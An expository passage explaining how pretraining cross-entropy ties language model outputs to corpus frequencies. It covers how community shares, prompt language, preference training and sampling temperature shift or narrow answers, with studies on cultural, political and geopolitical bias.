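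For each prediction that a model makes in pretraining, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the penalty, and a token with a probability of one eighth adds 3 bits. Researchers call the average penalty the *cross-entropy*, and pretraining adjusts the parameters to make it as small as possible. Write p(x) for how often a continuation x occurs in the corpus and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The cross-entropy is then

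H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the average number of bits it takes to encode text from p using a code designed for q. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the corpus, does not depend on the model. It measures how unpredictable the text would be even to someone who knew all its frequencies. D(p‖q) is the divergence of the model from the corpus. It is never negative and equals zero only when q(x) = p(x) for every continuation. The best possible model therefore reproduces the frequencies of the corpus exactly, and the formula contains no term for how often anything happens in the world.

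Suppose that 74 per cent of the answers to a certain question in a corpus are "yes" and 26 per cent are "no". A model's average penalty is lowest, at 0.83 bits, when it gives "yes" a probability of 74 per cent. The penalty is 1 bit at 50 per cent and 0.98 bits at 90 per cent. If the population is evenly divided on the question, a probability of 50 per cent would match the population, but pretraining would push the model away from it and towards 74 per cent.

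A model that gave "yes" a probability of 1 would do worst of all, because the first "no" in the text would make its penalty infinite. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of penalty a coverage metric, since a low score requires the model to cover as much of the text's distribution as it can. Pretraining therefore keeps minority answers at roughly their share of the text. If those answers are missing from what users see, the cause is more likely to be post-training or the way a program picks one answer from the distribution.

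No real model reaches the minimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect real models to get overall frequencies about right. Suppose a partly trained model gives "yes" 60 per cent where the text has 74. Multiplying all its "yes" probabilities by a common factor would lower the penalty, and this adjustment is simple enough that training should find it. The paper makes this argument for answers that a model rates above a certain threshold, but it applies to any group of answers whose probabilities the model can raise together. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, made the match worse.

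### A corpus as a mixture of communities

Many communities contribute to a corpus, and its frequencies are an average of theirs:

p(text) = Σ w_g p(text | g)

Here p(text | g) is the probability of a piece of text in the writing of community g, and w_g is that community's share of the corpus. The shares add up to 1. Because they are shares of text rather than of people, someone who writes a thousand pages counts a thousand times as much as someone who writes one, and someone who writes nothing doesn't count.

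Take two communities, A and B, with equal populations. A wrote 90 per cent of the text and B wrote 10 per cent. Asked a certain question, members of A say yes 80 per cent of the time and members of B 20 per cent, and each community's writing reflects its members' opinions accurately. In the population as a whole, the rate of "yes" is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

A model that reproduces the corpus perfectly gives

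0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The model's answer matches the text but is 24 points too high as an estimate of the population. The error equals the difference between A's share of the text and its share of the people (0.9 − 0.5), multiplied by how far the communities disagree (0.8 − 0.2). If either difference is zero, so is the error. A and B agree on the boiling point of water, for example, so it hardly matters who wrote the text about it. A skewed corpus causes the largest errors on questions where people with more access to publishing hold different opinions from people with less.

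The weights also vary by subject, because communities don't write about everything in the same proportions. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Matches made up 1.64 per cent of the documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. State-written text therefore has much more weight in a model's default answer about Xi Jinping than in its answer about football. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the official sites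 would have kept most of the wording.

### How a prompt changes the weights

A prompt contains evidence about what sort of text it comes from, and the model's answer depends on that evidence. By Bayes' rule, the share of community g after a prompt is

w_g p(prompt | g) / Σ w_h p(prompt | h)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the communities. Suppose the prompt includes a cue, such as a local spelling or the name of a village, that is nine times as common in B's writing as in A's. Out of every 1,000 pages in the corpus, A wrote 900 and B wrote 100. If the cue appears on 1 per cent of A's pages and 9 per cent of B's, it appears on nine pages by A and nine by B. The weights are now even, and the model says yes 50 per cent of the time.

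That happens to be the rate in the whole population, but only because of the strength of the cue. A weaker or stronger cue gives a different answer:

| How many times more common the cue is in B's text | B's weight after the cue (%) | Model's rate of "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10 | 74 |
| 3 | 25 | 65 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 81 | 90 | 26 |
| Found only in B's text | 100 | 20 |

Someone from B has to supply a very strong cue to get an answer typical of B, while someone from A needs no cue because the default of 74 per cent is already close to A's 80. Even a cue nine times as common in A's text as in B's would raise that default only to 79 per cent.

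*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposes a similar theory in which each document in the corpus has a hidden "concept" and the model infers from the prompt which concept applies. The paper proves that a model can learn a task this way from a few examples, even though prompts look different from ordinary documents, provided each example carries enough information to outweigh the mismatch. In the paper's experiments, removing the hidden concepts from the training data removed much of the effect. However, the proof assumes that the model fits its corpus exactly, and the experiments used a small artificial dataset, so the paper explains how a prompt could select part of the corpus but doesn't show how precisely large models do it.

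The formula also shows a weakness in the most obvious cue, naming the group. If a prompt says the speaker belongs to B, the passages that resemble it will include A's descriptions of B, and if A wrote nine tenths of the text, these descriptions could easily be the majority. The model may then answer the way A's writers imagine members of B would. A cue that only members of B would write, such as their own dialect, doesn't have this problem, but a user from B who writes in a standard language won't supply it.

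### Changing the text and keeping the model

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a web corpus, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on basic language and numeracy, but talkie did clearly worse on knowledge. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

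The team suspects that scanning errors and differences in subject matter account for much of the remaining gap. In a separate test, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional software got only 30 per cent of the benefit that models got from human transcriptions of the same texts. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the century the text comes from, but it is hard to explain talkie's picture of the world by scanning errors. Nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were harder for talkie to predict when the events came after its cut-off, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the chat version rates a second world war as unlikely and describes 2026 as an age of steamships, railways and penny novels.

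Even talkie's anachronisms come from its training. It has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany because some documents with wrong dates or modern introductions got past the filter. An early, smaller version also answered in bulleted lists because a present-day assistant graded its answers during post-training.

Waight and colleagues tested how political text in a model's training data affects its answers. They took Llama 2, a Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. They then gave each version the same post-training in English. They asked the models 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and counted how often the new model's answer was more favourable to the government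 than the original model's, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was more favourable nearly 80 per cent of the time.

All three sets of documents raised it, but scripted news raised it most. Since the other news matched the scripted news in language, topic and date, the difference between them comes from what was written about those topics. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy, while training on 64,000 documents of general web text did not change the original answer.

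An earlier experiment of this kind found a much weaker effect. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan corpora of news and social media. The models' answers on the political compass test generally moved toward the political leaning of the text, but most of the shifts were small. On a scale from −10 to 10, RoBERTa's position on social values moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on social media and 0.64 after training on news.

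The mixture formula suggests why the results differ. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had already been trained on a lot of English text about politics, so a new partisan corpus changed the weights only slightly. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could make up much of its Chinese-language data on Chinese politics. The measures also differ, since the 80 per cent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Both experiments added the new text at the end of training, where it may have more influence than if developers had mixed it in from the start. Waight and colleagues say they cannot know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models.

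### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also search a model's corpus for the origin of its outputs, without changing the model. Li, Goel and colleagues did this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) with OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They gave the model sentences to complete, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", for 110 nationalities and ethnic groups, and sampled 300 completions for each. They ran a similar prompt about clothing, then listed every food and garment in the completions.

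For each item and culture, researchers searched Dolma for documents that mentioned both close together and were mainly about that culture. They counted an item as memorised for a culture if the documents linking it to that culture made up a far larger share of its appearances than those linking it to other cultures. Miso soup met this test for Japan and biryani met it for India, but roast turkey did not meet it for any culture.

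The model tended to have more memorised items for cultures that more documents mentioned. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Thirteen of the 110 cultures had no memorised food and 65 had no memorised garment. Part of the correlation may come from the method, since a culture that appears in more documents has more chances to pass the test. Still, when the researchers checked their labels with 257 people born in eight of the countries, the memorised items largely agreed with what these people considered typical of their own culture.

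Memorised items averaged only about 4 per cent of the answers about food and under 1 per cent of those about clothing, though for Mexican food the figure was 42 per cent. Generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts appeared in 79 per cent of the answers about food and 91 per cent of those about clothing. Almost all the generic garments occurred at least a thousand times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones. When the training data contained little about a culture, the model's answers also included items from better-documented cultures, such as kimonos in answers about Koreans.

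Li and colleagues acknowledge that generic answers can be correct. Most people in most countries probably are wearing a shirt. But the model gives that answer whether it has learned a lot about a culture or nothing at all, and a reader can't tell which from the answer.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues applied the same idea to politics in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled documents from the corpora of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and classified them with other language models. Only about 5 per cent of the documents in the pretraining corpora leaned left or right, but among these there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They then estimated which side the text favoured on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, and compared these estimates with the models' answers to 239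 statements from European voting-advice sites.

The positions in the text and in the answers correlated at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already about 0.92 before any post-training. For Pythia, many of whose answers were invalid, it was 0.66 and could have arisen by chance. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the positions in the pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96, so each model would presumably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues call their result an association and do not claim that changing the text would change the answers proportionally. The experiments with Llama 2 and the partisan corpora are better evidence of how changing the text affects the answers.

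### The language of the prompt

The language a user writes in is one of the strongest cues. Text in Hindi comes almost entirely from people who know Hindi, so if the formula held exactly, a question in Hindi would reduce the weight of everyone else's writing to almost nothing.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested whether the language of a question is enough to change which culture the answer reflects. They wrote 20 requests for advice on matters such as health, business and education that didn't indicate a country, and gave them to five small and medium-sized models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. They translated the answers into English and had another language model assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. It assigned most answers to the culture associated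 with the question's language. The labels probably overstate this association, because translated text can keep traces of the original language and the grader had to pick one of the six cultures even when an answer had no cultural content.

In a second test, which did not depend on a grader's impression, Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 factual questions about life in 29 regions and put them to the Chinese model Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on each country varied with the language of the question by more than chance would explain. Adding different random strings of characters to the questions made no comparable difference. Users who ask in Hindi tend to get answers with more Indian context, but all the models gave their best answers in English, and those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse.

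The same pattern appears in politics. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3 per cent of pairs. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching from English to Mandarin moved all eleven models towards pro-China answers, wherever their developers were based. On average, the language of the question mattered about as much as the country where the model was built.

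To test whether people simply write more warmly about their own country in their own language, Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with a free press there was little difference, and sometimes the local answers were more critical. Differences in what newspapers are allowed to print would produce this pattern, but a general warmth towards one's own country would not.

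These audits used finished assistants, whose post-training may also differ by language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers, and outsiders cannot easily separate these influences. Base models are a better test of the corpus's effect. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions and attributes most geopolitical bias to post-training, but its figures also show an effect of the training text. All seven base models moved towards pro-China answers when the prompt was in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81 points on the study's scale. If the direction were random, all seven would agree only once in 64 times. After post-training, the shifts ranged from −0.99 to +2.64. The corpus seems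 to shift answers slightly in a consistent direction, and post-training can strengthen or reverse that shift.

The language of a prompt does not limit a model to patterns from text in that language as cleanly as the formula implies. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit et al., 2025) tested four multilingual models with sentences from social media in nine Asian languages. Each sentence had a gap that only a local name, dish or place would fit, but the models rated a Western one as more probable in 30 to 40 per cent of comparisons. In a Korean sentence about what to drink in Korea, both the language and the subject are strong cues for a local answer, yet such cues were often not enough. One probable reason is that the languages share a single set of parameters. In the Llama 2 experiment, training on Chinese articles also changed the model's answers in other languages, most in Japanese and, to a lesser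 extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese.

Asking a model questions in another language also moves its answers towards what people have written in that language, which may differ from what its speakers think. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) had models predict the opinions of Chinese survey respondents and found that asking in Chinese did not consistently improve accuracy. Most models did better in Chinese on capitalism and two did better on individualism, but the language made little difference on most other topics.

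### Where the formula is too simple

The derivation assumes a model that can represent any set of frequencies and sees enough text to learn them all. Real models have a limited number of parameters, and they forget. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Chang and others that a model loses a fact during pretraining unless the fact reappears soon enough. A real model may therefore learn nothing about a garment that appears in a handful of documents, even though an ideal model would give it a small but accurate probability. In the example, this would push B's answers below the 10 per cent weight that B's text should have.

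Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models can do poorly with very common words as well as rare ones. They asked models to pick out names, foods and places from Arabic passages and from English translations of them. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 identified 96 per cent of Western places but only 81 per cent of Arab ones. In English, it identified nearly all of both. Naous and Xu then counted how often each item occurred in mC4, a public web corpus they used in place of the models' undisclosed training data. Models did best with items that occurred between 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did poorly with some that occurred fewer than ten times and with those that occurred over a million times.

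The explanation is that many Arab place names are also ordinary Arabic words, while Western names spelled in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning. One Arab place name means "proposed", and the name of the dish makloube also means "flipped". When a place name occurs a million times, most of those occurrences may have nothing to do with the place. Even the largest models barely reached 70 per cent on the most frequent Arab place names with other meanings, compared with nearly 90 per cent on those without. The same strings of letters can have further meanings in Persian, Urdu and other languages written in Arabic script.

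The way developers split text into tokens makes this worse. A common word gets its own token, so the place and the adjective share the same token, and the model can distinguish them only by the surrounding words. Accuracy was lowest for ambiguous names that formed a single token, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more such tokens, did worse than those with medium ones. Collecting more Arabic text would help with the rare names but not necessarily with the ambiguous ones. So the imbalance of the corpus is not the only source of the apparent preference for the West.

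Developers also alter the weights deliberately. Here w_g is a community's share of the text that the model processes in training, which can differ from its share of the collected files because some files are processed more than once. Training on B's pages nine times for every pass over A's would equalise the weights and bring the model's default to 50 per cent when the prompt contains no cue. But repeating text is a poor substitute for having more of it, because repetition adds no new opinions or facts, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that it makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word.

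In practice, developers more often give extra weight to text that their filters rate highly. Ceron and colleagues report that the last 10 per cent of OLMo 3's pretraining computation goes to a more heavily filtered collection, less than a twentieth the size of the main one. Any slant in a quality filter therefore affects the model twice, first by influencing which texts enter the corpus and then by influencing which of those texts get additional training.

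The prediction is also more reliable for short answers than for long ones, so a one-word answer to a survey question should follow the corpus more closely than a thousand-word story does. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the corpus text before it. When it writes an essay, it continues its own words, and small errors accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that a model's output typically starts out about as varied as its training text and becomes more random as it gets longer. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* proves that, in the worst case, even a model with an almost perfect cross-entropy can drift far from the corpus over a long enough text.

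## How instruction tuning and sampling change the outputs

In the example of communities A and B, a base model that matched its corpus would reply "yes" to about 74 of every 100 users. An assistant built from that model may reply "yes" to nearly all of them, or to far fewer than 74. Post-training changes the probabilities of the answers, and a sampling program then uses those probabilities to pick one, often with settings that make the most likely answers even more likely.

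### What post-training rewards

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect example conversations, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict the assistant's side. The penalty is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, so the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in the examples. If the examples contain only one answer to a question that thousands of people have answered in different ways on the web, the penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability.

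*Preference training* often follows. People or models compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward r(y), a score that predicts how much raters would like an answer y. Training then looks for probabilities π(y) that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π‖π_base)

where D is the same divergence as in the pretraining formula, here with natural logarithms, and β sets the cost of moving away. (In practice the starting point is often the fine-tuned model.) Collecting the terms turns this expression into a constant minus β D(π‖π*), where

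π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

A divergence is never negative, so the best result is π = π*. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose β is 0.1. If "yes" and "no" earn the same reward, "yes" stays at 74 per cent. If raters prefer "no" and its reward is 0.2 higher, the odds of "no" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and "yes" falls to 28 per cent. The same advantage for "yes" would raise "yes" to 95 per cent. A small difference in raters' preferences can therefore outweigh a large majority in the corpus.

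Raters can also sharpen the majority without caring about the question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, consider raters who slightly prefer text that sounds familiar. A base model's probability for an answer is a rough measure of familiarity, so they split the reward into the answer's real merit and a bonus for typical text:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_base(y)

Putting this into the solution gives

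π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which increases the advantage of answers that were already common. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. If "yes" and "no" also have equal merit, their probabilities become proportional to 0.74² and 0.26², so "yes" rises from 74 to 89 per cent.

To test whether raters prefer typical text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers that a base model found more probable tended to get higher helpfulness scores, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence of the preference, though part of the effect may be a preference for clear writing, which correctness scores don't measure. It doesn't show how much any particular assistant's outputs have narrowed, because that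 depends on β and the scale of the reward, which differ between developers.

Developers often want narrower answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes tasks that variation harms, such as answering factual questions and refusing dangerous requests, from tasks that it helps, such as brainstorming and representing different groups. A single question can require both consistency and variation. For example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs consistent facts about dosages and a varied list of treatments. Preference training applies the same formula to all these cases, so a method that makes a model's answers about capital cities more reliable can also make its descriptions of family life more uniform.

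### Temperature

After training, the sampling program can reshape the probabilities again. Its main setting is the *temperature*, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling:

p_T(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour likely answers, and as the temperature approaches 0, the program always takes the most likely one.

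| Temperature | Rate of "yes" when the model gives it 74% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 99.5% |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% |

For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.5 has exactly the same effect as the typicality bonus with α equal to β, because both square the probabilities. When the two are combined, a model that preference training has moved to 89 per cent "yes" would say "yes" 98.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The share of "no" answers would have fallen from a quarter in the corpus to about one in 67. For longer answers the match is only approximate, because the program applies the temperature to one token at a time.

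Raising the temperature does not make a model more representative. In the table, it moves the rate towards 50 per cent, which matches the population only by coincidence, since the rate would move that way whatever the population thought. If B's members made up three quarters of the population and the corpus stayed the same, the true rate would be 35 per cent, but no temperature would bring the model's rate below 50 per cent. Real models also choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in a given place, and a high temperature makes those more likely.

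To avoid nonsense, many programs discard unlikely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90 per cent, and drops the rest. With the breakfast prompt, "rice" had a probability of 1 per cent, so the program might remove it. Users would then never see "rice" as an answer, even though the model had learned that some people eat it for breakfast.

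Post-training can also concentrate the probabilities so much that temperature hardly matters. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent. On some tasks the model made its first choice about a million times as probable as its second. At that ratio, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

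### Where in training the answers narrow

Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. They gave each model five target distributions, such as a fair coin or equal chances for the numbers 1 to 5, and measured the share of probability it put in the wrong place, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, which rose to 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 after post-training. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage, the error was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

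To test whether any extra training could have caused this, Jang and colleagues looked at a Qwen model whose developers had continued its pretraining on trillions of tokens, much of them code. Its error was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's. They also took the change that post-training made to the parameters and added fractions of it to the base model. The larger the fraction, the worse the model matched the targets. These tests are strong evidence that post-training causes the narrowing. However, base models were also far from perfect, and few people use an assistant to generate random numbers.

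Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked models questions closer to ordinary use. They wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, 20 on each of 66 subjects from folklore to labour markets, and translated them from English into 23 other languages. The resulting dataset, CROQ, has 31,680 questions, none of which names a place. In a typical question, they asked the model what values shape family life "in region/place" and told it to be brief and choose the place itself. Another model then listed the countries in each answer, with 98 per cent accuracy on the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand.

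The language of the question had the largest effect. On average, about two thirds of the references were to a country where that language is official, which fits the earlier finding that language is a strong cue to culture. The most common other countries were Japan and the United States. The table excludes references to Japan in answers to Japanese questions and to the United States in answers to English ones.

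| Model | References to countries where the question's language is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

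The paper says at one point that six of the eight models preferred Japan, but its counts show that five did, while two preferred the United States and Gemini was tied. "Obsessed" is also too strong for the results as a whole, since the roughly 13,300 references to Japan in the table amount to about 5 per cent of the models' roughly 253,000 answers. The preference is much stronger in English, where Japan came up 2,893 times in 10,560 answers and the United States 2,028 times. It also varies by subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, while Japan came third on politics and fourth on history.

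When asked questions in languages with little text online, the models seldom mentioned foreign countries. On average, a model named 157 countries in answer to English questions and 38 in answer to Amharic questions. Across the 24 languages, the number of countries named correlated strongly with the language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). This suggests that pretraining affects how many places a model can name in a language, although languages with a lot of web text probably also have more post-training examples.

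To see where the preference for a few countries came from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the English questions, reworded as sentences to complete, to eight base models and their post-trained versions. They scored how evenly each model spread its references over the countries it named, from 0 (all to one country) to 1 (perfectly even). The score fell after post-training in seven of the eight pairs, for example from 0.81 to 0.63 for Mistral 7B, and rose only for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. The post-trained models generally concentrated more of their references on a few countries, even though six of the eight named more countries than their base versions. Mistral, for example, went from 91 to 160. The score slightly exaggerates this concentration, because naming many extra countries once or twice each also makes the spread less even.

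In all four OLMo models whose training stages were compared, the score fell most at supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 after pretraining, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 at the end. Later training partly reversed the fall in three of the models and continued it in the other. The researchers conclude that the bias first clearly appears at supervised fine-tuning, not during pretraining. However, the base models already referred often to the United States and gave Japan a substantial share of references, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified these preferences more than it created them. Nobody has shown why fine-tuning favours Japan in particular, since the study did not examine the fine-tuning examples.

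### Comparison with people

A model that always gives the same answer represents a population poorly only if people's answers vary more. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) therefore compared models with people on two tasks. It tested five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training, but most of the models without it had already had some instruction tuning, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of preference training.

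In the first task, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Different people's choices differed more than one person's two choices did, which shows that individuals have their own associations rather than all sharing the same loose ones. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 participants with each model and measured the same gap. It was 15.82 for people and smaller for every model. Preference training reduced the models' gap by a further 0.5 on average, a small but statistically clear effect.

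The second task asked which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a population holds more than one version of a concept. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. It was much lower for most language models, and preference training lowered it by another 0.08 on average. Unlike people, the models did not show more variety about politicians than about animals, perhaps because developers train them to be careful about politics.

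The two Gemma models did not follow the general pattern in some conditions, and all ten models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. The people were mostly American, so the comparison provides little evidence about how models differ from a more varied population. It is still better evidence of lost variety than tests that only compare models with each other, because it includes human answers. Models without preference training also fell short, which suggests that this training causes only part of the shortfall.

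### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A minority answer may be missing from a model's outputs because the model never learned it, or because the model learned it but doesn't produce it. More training text would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tried to distinguish the two cases in 18 open models, using mythology. They took 27 roles, such as the sun god, from an index that folklorists use to compare stories, and recorded who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Mesopotamian.

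Each model first received a sentence that gave a figure's name and role, but not the culture. A simple classifier then tried to identify the culture from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. On average it was right 79 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a classifier that saw only the spelling of the name. The models could pick the right figure from ten, one for each tradition, 67 per cent of the time, but when they had to supply the name themselves, they were right only 26 per cent of the time. Larger models did better, though even the best got only 43 per cent.

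In another test, the researchers copied internal activations from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another. This changed which culture's name the model preferred, most often when the activations were in the last quarter of the network. They conclude from this and the other results that models represent cultural differences but lose them at the final step, when turning the representation into words.

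Much of the evidence fits a simpler explanation, which is that recognising a name as Finnish is easier than recalling the name of the Finnish sun god, for people as well as for models. The multiple-choice test does not rule this out, because it gives the models the names. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its answers began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time, which looks more like guessing than a fixed preference for Zeus. The multiple-choice test provided clearer evidence of such a preference, as 49 per cent of the errors about Roman figures were their Greek counterparts. The scoring is also strict. The answer key gives Thor as the supreme sky god of Norse myth, although the paper acknowledges that the chief sky god is Odin.

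The study did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, so it cannot establish that post-training caused the gap. But its results show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the corpus lacked the fact.

A model can retain frequencies in the same way. GPT-4o could not produce a 70/30 mixture of A and B over many calls, but it gave the right percentages when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the mixture. That test was easy because the prompt had stated the percentages. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, with no frequencies in the prompt. When they asked models to name a US state, the answers were repeatedly California or Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the averages were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public training corpus, so the model had kept much of the corpus's distribution even though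 its ordinary answers did not show it.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Switching models helps users avoid one model's habits only if the new model doesn't share them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to 25 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers used an embedding model to convert each response into a vector, a list of numbers, and scored the similarity of two responses by comparing the directions of their vectors. A score of 1 means the directions are identical.

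When a model responded to the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its responses was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models, though from the same developer, gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. The paper calls this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind" and warns that it could make people's thinking more uniform.

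Responses to different requests usually score only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas.

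Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the pattern persisted in a newer set of 15 models, where responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Neither paper has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

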